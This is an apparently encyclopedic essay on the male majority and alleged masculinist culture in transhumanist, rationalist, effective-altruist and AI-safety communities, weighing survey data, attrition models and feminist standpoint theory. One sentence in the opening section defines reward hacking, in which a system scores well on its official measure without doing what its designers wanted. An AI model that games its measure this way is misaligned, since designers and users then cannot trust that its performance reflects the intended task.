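# Gender composition and masculinist culture in transhumanist, rationalist and AI-safety communities

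## The communities and the three claims in dispute

Transhumanists, rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers form four overlapping communities. Their best-known centres are the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London, and much of their activity is online. Most of their members are men. Feminist critics argue that this affects how women fare in the groups and which futures the groups imagine and work towards. Many members reject one or both arguments. The dispute matters outside the communities because their members fund and carry out much of the research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

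### What each group wants

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. The modern movement began in the 1980s with Extropianism, a subculture around the philosopher Max More. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), a critical history of how transhumanist ideas entered philanthropy, describes the Extropians as libertarians, often hostile to government, who wanted new technologies as fast as possible. By the late 1990s this reputation had become a liability. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, the sociologist James Hughes and others founded new organisations such as the World Transhumanist Association. In 2002 Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make the technologies safe and share them fairly.

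The rationalist community grew out of blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote a long series of posts on clear thinking between 2006 and 2009 and then founded the website LessWrong. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through his Harry Potter fan fiction. The community's other main site, Slate Star Codex, opened in 2013 and continues as Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists want to form true beliefs and act effectively on their goals. Many of them also fear that an AI more capable than people would wipe out humanity.

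Effective altruism (EA), named in 2011, is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Its early members gave largely to malaria bednets and deworming programmes, and thousands have pledged at least a tenth of their income. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a key, or the key, moral priority of our time. Gleiberman treats a 2003 paper by Bostrom as the guiding text of this turn to longtermism. The paper argues that the future could hold vastly more people than the present, especially if humanity settles space. Bostrom estimated that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10<sup>29</sup> human lives. But a catastrophe could prevent settlement altogether, a far greater loss than any delay. The paper therefore concludes that a utilitarian who wants the largest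 total of worthwhile lives should work first on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently curtail its prospects.

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worries into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its official measure without doing what its designers wanted. Unlike the other three communities, AI safety is a line of work, so a researcher can study reward hacking without being a transhumanist or an effective altruist.

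### Shared people, money and houses

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) contend that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace the path of an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the group's online forums. The discussions there lead her to a career in AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers that other members post on the same forums.

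According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, effective altruists account for a small part of all global health and animal welfare work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up early. The largest funder in the article is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI from January 2024 on. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, according to a disclosure in the article. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, began as a project of another safety nonprofit and has hired from Coefficient Giving and the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours.

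Home life and work also overlap, at least in the Bay Area. A February 2023 TIME investigation described a Victorian house in San Francisco where effective altruists, AI researchers, rationalists and young women founders lived together to escape high rents. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house regularly hosted EA events, though it had no formal tie to the movement. Transformer's reporter found that Bay Area safety researchers commonly have close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Personal ties also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told the reporter that it was "just so much easier" to hire someone he already knew. A mostly male team that recruits this way will probably stay mostly male.

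The communities still differ considerably in what they believe. An effective altruist may spend a career on malaria and have no interest in AI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists in its sample as lukewarm about the movement's shift toward longtermism and about the idea that longtermism should be its main focus. Some safety researchers came from ordinary computer science departments, where AI safety was a fringe subject until recently and is now fashionable.

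### Membership without a roster

None of these groups has formal membership, so they are hard to count. LessWrong's volunteer organisers have run a census of the site, on and off, since 2009. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The community is very unlikely to have shrunk by 98 percent in four years, so much of the variation must come from how widely the organisers advertised the survey. In the announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the organiser still calls the demographic data "our best view" of who is in the community, and that is probably right. Surveys of effective altruists are larger, but no one knows that movement's true make-up either, so no one can check whether the people who answer are typical. If loosely attached members skip the survey, and women are more or less likely than men to be loosely attached,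 the percentages will be off by an unknown amount.

Informality also makes it less clear who is responsible. Anyone can call themselves an effective altruist, and the movement has no official leaders who could expel them. Julia Wise, who has long handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that supports the community, told TIME that sometimes an accused person had only "attended an event a couple years ago". She asked how to tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem".

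Power in the movement is less diffuse than membership, even if no one is in charge of conduct. Many of the women who spoke to TIME did so anonymously because, they said, a small number of people and organisations control the desirable jobs.

### TESCREAL

Critics often discuss all of these groups under one name, TESCREAL. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmists, like extropians, look forward to spreading through space and creating new kinds of mind.

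Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including sexism, remain widespread in the movement to build it. In a later reference-work entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres describes a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and wants to create "posthumans" who will colonise the universe. The term has entered scholarship. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, relies on it to explain the field's origins.

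The main objection is that the label lumps unlike groups together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, even though many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. (Torres denies having said that every effective altruist is a TESCREAList.) Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has remarked that he has "never in my life met a cosmist". Hughes, the transhumanist who called for a more egalitarian movement in 2002, and his co-author Eli Sennesh object that the critics ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog objects to the form of the argument, saying that one can discredit anything by putting it in an arbitrary set with bad things.

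That last point is too strong here, because the communities share funders, forums and houses, so the set is not arbitrary. Brennan grants that the term describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except liberal democracy.

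The label is too broad for questions about women, though, so a claim about gender in these communities needs to specify which community it is about. A survey of effective altruists provides no figure for transhumanists, and an assault in a San Francisco group house is poor evidence about philosophers in Oxford.

### Gender composition, androcentrism and masculinist culture

Gender composition means the shares of men, women and others in a group. It does not by itself show how the group behaves. For example, an amateur radio club might have eighteen men and two women, but if the members take turns in the chair, draw lots for speaking slots, and send complaints to an outsider whose rulings bind everyone, a woman who joins can expect the same treatment as a man.

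A masculinist culture is one whose norms and ideals treat traits or interests associated with men as the standard, whoever holds them. A sales firm could have equal numbers of men and women at every rank and still have a masculinist culture if its managers promote the people who interrupt most, work through the night and never mention their children. Some women would do well there, and some would enforce the norms as strictly as any man.

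Androcentric thinking takes men's experience as the human default without noticing it. For example, an engineer who tests seat belts only on a dummy of average male build may have no views about manliness, but he has forgotten that half the passengers are women. The sales managers, by contrast, know who works for them and prize certain traits anyway.

### Composition, culture and imagination

Critics of the four communities make three separate claims, and they often run them together.

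The composition claim is that the groups are mostly male. Good head counts showing a male majority would support it, while near-equal numbers, or proof that the surveys badly over-sample men, would undermine it. Critics and defenders largely agree on this claim, but they argue about the size of the majority and the reasons for it.

The culture claim is that the groups' norms disadvantage or endanger women. Women inside the movement and the journalists who interviewed them have pressed it hardest. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had volunteered at EA conferences, wrote on an EA forum in November 2022 that the culture was hostile toward women and that men controlled most of the access to funding. Wise acknowledges that harassment has occurred but doubts that the movement itself is to blame. Testimony and documents can establish that particular women came to harm. To show that the groups' norms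 contributed, one would also want evidence that complaints systematically fail, that women leave because of how men treat them, or that harassment is more common than among people of similar age, city and profession. If the rates were the same as in Bay Area technology generally, the critics would be wrong to single these communities out, though the women in them would be in no less danger.

The imagination claim is that who belongs to the groups shapes which futures they picture and pursue. It comes mostly from feminist scholars, some of whom draw on standpoint theory, the thesis that social position affects what people can readily know. The claim would gain support if men and women with the same training wanted different futures, or if a group's priorities changed when its membership did. It would lose support if women in these communities thought much as the men do, or if groups with many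 more women reached the same conclusions. Even if the claim were proven, the groups' ideas about AI could still be right.

None of these claims follows from another. The radio club is mostly male without having a bad culture, and the sales firm's culture is masculinist even though men are not a majority there. A mostly male community could also have a peculiar vision of the future for reasons unrelated to its gender composition. Gleiberman attributes the longtermist agenda to its founders' transhumanism and the financial interests of technology billionaires. Brennan suspects that Torres's real dislike is of analytic moral philosophy, whose practitioners are fond of repugnant thought experiments. Neither explanation depends on gender, but men predominate in both philosophy and technology, so gender may still play an indirect role.

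The claims could still be linked as cause and effect. Bad treatment might drive women out, making a group more male, and the remaining men might then take less interest in problems the women had raised. Each step needs its own evidence, beginning with records of who left and why.

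## How many women there are, and why so few

Women make up about an eighth of respondents to Astral Codex Ten's reader survey and nearly a third of the latest applicants to MATS, an AI-safety research fellowship. The reasons for the imbalance are harder to determine than its size.

### Effective altruists

The longest-running record for effective altruism is the EA Survey, an opt-in online questionnaire first run in 2014. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. About 29 percent of them came through a link in an email, 19 percent through the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 15 percent through Astral Codex Ten.

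| Year | Answered the gender question | Men | Women | Non-binary or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 4.9% |

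Men's share fell by eight points up to 2018 and has stayed between 66 and 71 percent since. Women's share dropped by three points between 2022 and 2024, which is more than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. But 39 percent fewer men and 47 percent fewer women answered in 2024. Women may have been more likely than men to leave the movement, or more likely to ignore the questionnaire.

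Conference registrations provide an independent check on the survey. At the 2022 EA Global conferences, the movement's main gatherings, 33 percent of registered attendees were women or non-binary, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The comparable figure in that year's EA Survey is about 34 percent. People have to apply to attend EA Global, so attendees are keener than average, and the close match between the two figures applies only to these keener members. Women and non-binary people were 43 percent of the speakers and hosts, whom CEA invites partly with gender balance in mind.

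### Rationalists and transhumanists

The rationalists are more heavily male. In LessWrong's 2011 census, 89 percent of the 1,090 respondents were male and 8.4 percent were female. The women's share was three times what it had been in 2009, but there has been little clear change since. *2022 Survey Results* lists 162 male and 21 female respondents. In the 2024 census, 23 of the 274 people who answered the question about sex at birth (8.4 percent) said they were female. That sample is small enough that five more or fewer women would change their share by almost two percentage points.

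The share of women also depends on whether a survey asks about sex at birth or gender. The 2024 census asked about both, and 11.7 percent of respondents were women by gender, a figure that includes 14 transgender women among the 32. The gap between the two measures was wider in 2023, when 10.7 percent of respondents were female at birth and about 15 percent were women by gender. Mixing the measures can skew comparisons between years, or between LessWrong and other groups, by several percentage points.

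*ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 5,975 participants, more than twenty times as many as answered the LessWrong census the year before. Every subscriber gets the survey by email, so it probably reaches more casual readers than the census, which depends on people noticing a post. The organiser of the LessWrong census analysed the blog's data in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* and found that 87.8 percent of respondents were male and 12.1 percent female. This fits the organiser's impression from many in-person meetups that 80 to 90 percent of attendees are men.

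Transhumanists are the hardest to count. James Hughes surveyed the members of the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s and found a large male majority. The survey is nearly twenty years old and covered only members who responded, so it is a weak guide to who holds transhumanist views today.

### AI-safety trainees

AE Studio, a software company, surveyed alignment researchers and found about nine men for every woman. Newcomers to the field are more mixed. MATS, a mentorship program, places around 120 fellows with around 100 mentors in each cohort. For its winter 2023–24 cohort, there were 4.6 men for every woman among applicants, four among admitted fellows and twelve among mentors. By summer 2024, the ratio among applicants had fallen to 2.6.

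MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives later figures for the four cohorts up to summer 2026. The last two columns show the share of applicants who met the mentors' standard for admission.

| Cohort | Men applying | Women applying | Men per woman | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 377 | 126 | 3.0 | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 597 | 228 | 2.6 | 7.0% | 5.3% |
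| 9 | 484 | 205 | 2.4 | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 430 | 2.1 | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The ratio rose back to 3.0 after summer 2024 and then fell in each cohort. Across the four cohorts, 8.2 percent of the men and 7.8 percent of the women passed, so the selection process does not seem to be what keeps women out. The table covers only people who completed the application and stated a gender, so it omits over 800 of the roughly 2,200 applicants that MATS (2026) counts for cohort 10. MATS cannot tell whether its own efforts or a change in who is interested in AI safety brought in more women.

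ARENA, another AI-safety training programme, had a similar mix in its eighth intake, which received 571 applications. Seven of the 26 people who finished were women.

The share of men is much higher among mentors than among applicants. This could be partly because mentors are senior people who entered the field when it was smaller and more male. If that is the only reason, the share of men among mentors should start to fall as recent fellows gain experience. It will fall much less if women tend to leave before they become senior.

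### What a volunteer sample cannot show

The usual margin of error covers chance variation in a random sample, but not the possibility that some kinds of people are less willing to answer. If effective altruism were really 35 percent women, and women were two-thirds as likely as men to fill in the survey, about 26 percent of respondents would be women, which is what the 2024 survey found. A larger sample would not help, because the same bias would affect the extra respondents.

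The EA Survey may undercount women who are only loosely involved in the movement. Its organisers suspect that less engaged people tend to skip it, and in London, at least, women make up a larger share of the less engaged. In 2018, 44 percent of the EA London Facebook group's 1,797 members were women, while the regulars at the group's events were about three-quarters men. Any single figure for women in effective altruism therefore depends on whether joining a Facebook group counts as membership.

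Where a survey is advertised also affects the result. Roughly one respondent in seven reached the 2024 EA Survey through Astral Codex Ten. If those people were as male as the blog's readers overall, leaving them out would raise the women's share from 26 to about 29 percent. That increase is as big as the change between 2022 and 2024.

None of this threatens the basic finding that men far outnumber women. If LessWrong's readers were evenly split, women would have to be about a seventh as likely as men to answer the census to produce its results, and nobody has suggested a reason why they would be. But the surveys aren't reliable enough to settle questions about small differences or short trends, though people in these communities sometimes treat the surveys as if they were.

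### Feeder fields

One explanation is that these communities recruit from subjects that were already mostly male. Men make up roughly 80 percent of people in software engineering and physics and 60 percent in mathematics, whereas the humanities are about 60 percent women. Philosophy is an exception among the humanities, with a shortage of women even among undergraduate majors. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported LinkedIn data in which women's share of AI roles was about ten percentage points lower than their share of other roles, with the widest gap among top executives.

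LessWrong's census asks about occupation, which allows a rough test of whether the fields its users come from explain the shortage of women. In 2024, 58 percent of respondents worked or studied in computing, including AI. If computing is 80 percent male and everyone else came from fields with equal numbers of men and women, about a third of LessWrong's users should be women. Even if every respondent came from a field as male as software engineering, a fifth should be women. The actual figure was 11.7 percent. Feeder fields can account for a good part of LessWrong's imbalance, but something else must also be keeping the number of women down.

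The fields that the other groups recruit from may be enough to explain their gender ratios. Effective altruists, at 2.6 men per woman, fall between mathematics (1.5) and software engineering (4). Recent MATS applicants, at 2.1, are much less male than software engineers. This comparison makes MATS look a little more balanced than it should, since the fellowship also takes people for policy and strategy work, who are less likely to be programmers. Even so, about two men per woman among newcomers is not unusually high for a field that draws heavily on computing.

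The feeder-field explanation also leaves open why the feeder fields are mostly male, which its supporters sometimes overlook. Whatever keeps women out of philosophy or computing could also keep them out of an AI-safety reading group. *Why Is There Female Under-Representation among Philosophy Majors?* reviews several hypotheses about students' experiences in the classroom. One is that women feel they do not belong because few of their teachers and few of the authors they read are women. Another is that men and women have different interests, and the courses cater to the men's. Both could apply to a community whose most-read authors are nearly all men.

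Another hypothesis is that women are discouraged from entering fields thought to require brilliance. Academics in fields with few women, inside and outside the sciences, tend to believe that success in their field requires a lot of raw intellectual talent. Because stereotypes link such talent with men, students who pick up this belief may conclude that the field is not for women. Rationalists would be a natural group to test this on. The LessWrong census includes questions about IQ and SAT scores, and in 2024 it included one about how much people would pay for five more IQ points (the median answer was $20,000). These questions reflect an interest in intelligence, but the census did not measure whether respondents believe that only the very intelligent can contribute.

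### Whether the ideas appeal less to women

Gender did not predict agreement with effective altruism in a survey at New York University, which is the best evidence on whether fewer women join because fewer like the ideas. The 938 students, most of whom had not come across the movement before, read a one-page introduction to it and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. A quarter agreed fairly strongly, scoring 6 or 7. Men rated themselves as slightly more familiar with the movement beforehand (2.5 against 2.2 out of 7), but when the researchers checked the students' written explanations, men were no more likely than women to know what effective altruism was.

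This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that women find the basic principles off-putting, but weaker evidence about who would join. Agreeing with a page of text requires no commitment. 63 percent of these students said they could imagine giving away a tenth of their income, while at most 0.2 percent signed up for a newsletter. The introduction also dealt mainly with general principles, and a woman might accept all of them without wanting to spend her free time discussing superintelligence.

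In the general population, men are somewhat more likely than women to have heard of effective altruism. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* estimates that 7.6 percent of American men and 5.8 percent of American women have heard of it, or 3.0 and 2.1 percent on a stricter test of whether they can explain it. Assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population, 57 to 59 percent of those who have heard of it are male, compared with 69 percent of the EA Survey's respondents. Lower awareness among women could therefore explain part of the imbalance, but not most of it.

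Interests may affect what people work on within AI safety more than whether they enter it. Among 719 people who applied to MATS for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25, the most male-dominated interest was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. AI governance drew the most disproportionate interest from women. MATS attributes this difference to the gender ratios of the subjects applicants had studied, which would make it another effect of the feeder fields.

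### Friends and websites

Another explanation is that members recruit their friends, and men's friends are mostly men. The hiring habits that Transformer found among Bay Area safety researchers make this plausible for jobs. MATS also found that a reference from an AI-safety organisation predicts selection more strongly than any other kind of reference. Such references should favour people who already know someone in the field. If they do hold women back, the effect is too small to show up in the pass rates.

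The evidence on how people enter effective altruism as a whole goes against the explanation. In the 2024 EA Survey, about a quarter of the women and 15 percent of the men had first heard of the movement from someone they knew. Women were also more likely to have heard of it from 80,000 Hours or from a local or university group. Men were more likely to have come through podcasts, LessWrong and especially Astral Codex Ten, which introduced 9.9 percent of the men and 3.4 percent of the women. Around 60 percent of the people who arrived through a personal contact were male, compared with close to 90 percent of those who arrived through Astral Codex Ten.

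The rationalist sites explain only part of the imbalance, because they bring in too few people to account for all of it. If everyone who first heard of effective altruism from LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten were excluded, the survey's ratio would fall only from 2.6 men per woman to about 2.3. The sites may have had more influence in the past. In 2014, when men's share was at its highest, LessWrong was the most common way into the movement, bringing in 39 percent of respondents.

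### Coming once and not coming back

Women may also like the sound of a group but not want to stay once they have met it. The most telling figures on this come from EA London, where two organisers went through the attendance records from June 2016 to March 2018. They used software to guess each person's gender from their name and corrected some of the guesses by hand. They counted 681 men and 601 women. Women were a very slight majority of those who came only once.

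Women were less likely than men to return. About 31 percent of the men came to a second event, but only 20 percent of the women did. Women made up 47 percent of first-time attendees, 28 percent of those who came to four or more events, and 21 percent of those who came to seven or more. In London, at least, the shortage of women among regular attendees was not due to poor outreach.

In 2017 women made up 45 percent of the attendance at talks, reading groups and other non-social events, but 33 percent at socials, most of which were in pubs. Two women who were deeply involved in the Cambridge group told one of its members that they did not feel comfortable at pub socials. The records do not support the idea that women stayed away because they were outnumbered at their first event. First events were 49 percent female on average for women who never returned, compared with 45 percent for women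 who did.

Women interviewed in the London group talked mainly about the time that events took up. They did not regard drawbacks specific to women as a major factor in whether they attended, although they had occasionally met with sexual harassment and disliked hearing anti-feminist views at events. These women were all still attending, so the interviews missed anyone whom harassment had driven away. The interviewer recommended talking next to women who had stopped attending.

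The movement's reputation evidently did not deter women from coming in the first place in London from 2016 to 2018, when almost as many women as men attended. But the London records end five years before TIME published its investigation of sexual misconduct in the movement, and a woman who looks up effective altruism today will find very different things from what she would have found in 2017.

### Satisfaction and plans to stay

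Among people who stay, differences between men and women are small. In the 2024 EA Survey, men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10 on average, and everyone else rated it at 6.88. Men rated their likelihood of being involved in three years at 5.58 on a seven-point scale, and everyone else at 5.41. Both differences are statistically significant and remain after adjusting for other characteristics, such as engagement. For comparison, highly engaged respondents were half a point more satisfied than less engaged ones, and people who joined in 2024 were 1.3 points more satisfied than those who joined before 2010. At EA Global in 2022, women and non-binary attendees gave the conference 4.46 out of 5 for making them feel welcome, and men gave it 4.56.

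These scores are reassuring about current members but are little evidence about former ones, since a woman who left in anger in 2021 would not have filled in the 2024 survey. If unhappy women leave sooner than unhappy men, women's average satisfaction could even rise as the movement gets worse at keeping them. "Everyone else" also combines women with non-binary people, so the figures for women alone may differ a little.

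### Why newer cohorts have more women

In the EA Survey, women make up a larger share of respondents who joined recently than of those who joined long ago. The movement may have become better at attracting women, which is how people often interpret the difference, but the same pattern would appear if recruitment had not changed and women left faster than men.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that 1,000 people join in one year, of whom 350 are women and 650 are men, and that each year afterwards 15 percent of the remaining women and 12 percent of the remaining men leave. After eight years the numbers are:

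- women: 350 × 0.85<sup>8</sup> ≈ 95
- men: 650 × 0.88<sup>8</sup> ≈ 234

The cohort was 35 percent female at the start and is now about 29 percent female. Suppose also that every later cohort starts at 35 percent and loses members at the same rates. A survey in the eighth year will then find 35 percent women among the newcomers and 29 percent among the veterans. This will look like steady improvement, even though neither recruitment nor retention of women has improved.

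The departure rates in the example are reasonable guesses. Rethink Priorities, the think tank behind the EA Survey, estimated from earlier surveys that roughly 60 percent of effective altruists are still around after four or five years, which works out at losses of about 11 percent a year. (A count based on email addresses gave only 16 percent still around, but people change their addresses.)

Such losses could produce only part of the overall imbalance. If the movement took in equal numbers of men and women every year and lost 12 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women annually, it would settle at about 44 percent women. To reach the ratio in the 2024 survey from an equal intake, women would have to leave about 2.6 times as fast as men, or at 31 percent a year. That is very unlikely among established members, because men and women differ little in their plans to stay. It is much more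 believable for the first few months, when a third of the men and a fifth of the women in London came back a second time. If London is typical, most of the loss happens before people are involved enough to fill in a survey.

Surveys could separate better recruitment from faster departure by following the same people over time. Many respondents give an email address or log in, so the organisers can link their answers across surveys. They have already done this to see whether people on the political left were dropping out. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents on the left did not reappear in the linked 2024 data, about the same share as in the centre. A similar comparison by gender would show whether women disappear from the surveys faster, though some of the missing people will have skipped a survey without leaving the movement.

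If women do leave effective altruism at a higher rate than men, that would not be unusual. Zhao, Thoma and colleagues (2025) followed the publishing careers of 78,216 psychology researchers, more than 60 percent of them women. The women were more likely than the men to leave research, especially in the first years after their first paper, and the gap remained after adjustment for differences in publications, collaborators and institutions. Women are the majority in the field, so being outnumbered cannot be the reason. Higher losses of women from effective altruism would therefore not be enough to show that its male majority drives them out.

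University of Colorado Boulder researchers found that women leave American faculty jobs at higher rates than men at every career stage (*Analysis reveals that harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia*, 2023). The reason women cited most often was a harsh climate, which could include harassment or a feeling of not belonging. The women in the London interviews named time as the main factor, but they had stayed, so a fair comparison would need answers from women who left.

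## The feminist argument that makers shape the futures they imagine

Records of who left, and why, would help to explain how these communities stay mostly male. Feminist critics also ask what the people who remain go on to imagine. They argue that a mostly male group will picture the future differently from a mixed one, and often worse. The argument combines the work of several philosophers, most of whom were writing about science in general in the 1980s and 1990s. It runs like this:

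1. People's social position affects what they notice and value.
2. Men and women occupy different social positions.
3. A mostly male group will therefore share some blind spots.
4. Its pictures of the future will contain those blind spots.
5. The group has enough money and influence for its pictures to affect everyone else.

### Social position and knowledge

In her 1981 paper "Is the Sex of the Knower Epistemically Significant?", the philosopher Lorraine Code asked whether being a man or a woman affects what someone can know. The paper was among the first in feminist epistemology, the study of how gender affects knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology*.

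Most answers to Code's question start from the idea of situated knowledge, which is knowledge that reflects the knower's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock that frustrates a thief and comforts its owner, though neither is mistaken about it. In her influential 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway objects to scientists who write as if they had no perspective, which she calls the "god trick". She prefers "the view from a body", by which she means that researchers should admit what their perspective is and answer for how it affects their work. She also rejects relativism, because someone who thinks all views are equally good avoids having to answer for their own.

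Standpoint theory adds that some positions are better than others for seeing particular things. This is uncontroversial in simple cases, such as a mechanic knowing more than a driver about what is wrong with a car. Feminist standpoint theorists think marginalised people are better placed to notice certain things about power, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* says that research on power should therefore begin with their lives. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, calls the result "strong objectivity". She thinks the usual scientific checks are too weak, because repeating an experiment cannot expose an assumption that everyone who repeats it shares. Most standpoint theorists say that people have to reach a standpoint by thinking critically about power, and that being a woman is not enough to have one.

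One objection is that much knowledge does not depend on social position, including the mathematics and programming that make up much AI-safety research. Feminist epistemologists agree that arithmetic is the same for men and women, but they are interested in which questions people ask and what they assume when the evidence is ambiguous. In the sixteenth century, for example, astronomers could not detect any shift in the positions of the stars as the Earth moved. Some concluded that the Earth stands still, and others that the stars are very far away, because their background assumptions differed. Predictions about posthuman civilisations leave at least as much room for such assumptions.

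### What men and women have in common with their own sex

Standpoint theorists have explained the difference between men's and women's positions in several ways. Nancy Hartsock and Hilary Rose, both Marxist feminists, pointed to the work of raising children and caring for bodies. The person who looks after a household learns whose needs are unmet, while the others do not have to notice. Some early theorists, including Hartsock and Rose, also relied on a psychoanalytic account of childhood. According to this account, boys form their identity by separating from their mothers and girls by identifying with theirs, so men grow up more detached and keener on control, and women more attentive to relationships.

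Other feminists criticized such accounts as essentialist, meaning that they treat all women as sharing a single nature or predicament. María Lugones and Elizabeth Spelman argued in 1983 that "the standpoint of women" was that of relatively privileged white women who had assumed they spoke for all women. In AI, too, a Kenyan woman whose job is to filter violent text out of a chatbot's answers may have very little in common with a woman who manages researchers in San Francisco.

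Standpoint theorists have largely accepted the criticism. In 2003 the philosopher Alison Wylie reported a consensus that the members of a group need not think alike and that no standpoint is automatically superior. She kept the more modest claim that "insider-outsiders", people from subordinated groups who have to understand the world of the privileged to get by in it, sometimes have an advantage in solving particular problems. This claim is much easier to defend, but it supports weaker conclusions. A critic of AI safety who relies on it has to say which of women's experiences are relevant to which question.

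### Shared blind spots

Helen Longino's work explains how a whole group can miss something, even if its members are intelligent and honest. She thinks that everyone is biased, so objectivity has to come from people criticising one another. In her account, a community is objective if it meets four conditions:

- It has public places for criticism.
- Its members change their theories in response to criticism.
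- It has publicly recognised standards for judging claims.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, apart from real differences in expertise.

Values that everyone in a community shares tend to go uncriticized because nobody there has a reason to bring them up. Longino wants scientists to work with several competing models partly to make such values visible, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology*.

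The rationalist and EA forums largely meet the first condition, since anyone can read them and much of the activity there is argument. Equal authority is more doubtful in a movement where a few organisations control the desirable jobs. And a woman who goes to one meeting in a London pub and never returns will not be there to question the group's assumptions.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper about the assumptions behind artificial general intelligence, cites the economist Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry. The groups that managed the forests excluded women, who were the main users, and this made the management less fair and less efficient. People who gather firewood every day know things about a forest that a committee of non-gatherers does not. Similar oversights have affected scholarship. Hundleby, in *Thinking Outside-In*, says the belief that men, rather than women,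 developed the first human tools depended on sexism.

Class or profession might matter more than gender, however. Most women in AI safety went to the same kinds of university as the men, read the same books and live in the same expensive cities. A male nurse from Lagos might bring more unfamiliar experience to a Berkeley office than a female physicist from Stanford would. The objection is serious for communities this selective, because people who pass the same selection tend to resemble each other. Gender could still matter, as it did in the forests, where men and women from the same villages used the land differently. To answer the objection, researchers would have to compare men and women with the same training, as some surveys have tried to do.

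### Reason and control

The men in a group may share blind spots that have nothing to do with their ideas about the future. For example, a man who doesn't notice who cleans the group house can still have sensible views on space travel. Genevieve Lloyd and Evelyn Fox Keller suggest a closer connection between the two, through ideals of reason and control that Western culture has long associated with men.

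Lloyd's book *The Man of Reason* (1984) traces the association between reason and maleness through the history of philosophy. The Pythagorean table of opposites grouped male with light and good, and female with darkness and bad. Francis Bacon described nature as a woman and knowledge as mastery over her. Descartes believed women could use his method as well as men, but he separated pure thought from the practical, bodily life that society left mostly to women. Lloyd concludes that philosophers defined reason partly by excluding whatever they considered feminine, but she does not think logic works differently for women.

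Keller, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, argued that men's anxiety about seeming feminine partly explains the belief that scientists should be emotionally detached from what they study and learn about it by controlling it. She proposed instead "dynamic objectivity", in which loving attention to an object helps the scientist see it more clearly. Her main example was the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who spoke of having a feeling for the organism. Longino doubted that dynamic objectivity is better in general.

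Critics can easily apply these ideas to transhumanism. A mind uploaded to a computer would be intelligence without a body, and settling the galaxies would put an enormous amount of matter under human control. Gebru has a similar complaint about the rationalists. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, she said rationalism amounts to "let's act like robots". This is unfair to at least some rationalists, since Yudkowsky argued as early as 2007 that strong emotions are rational when the facts justify them.

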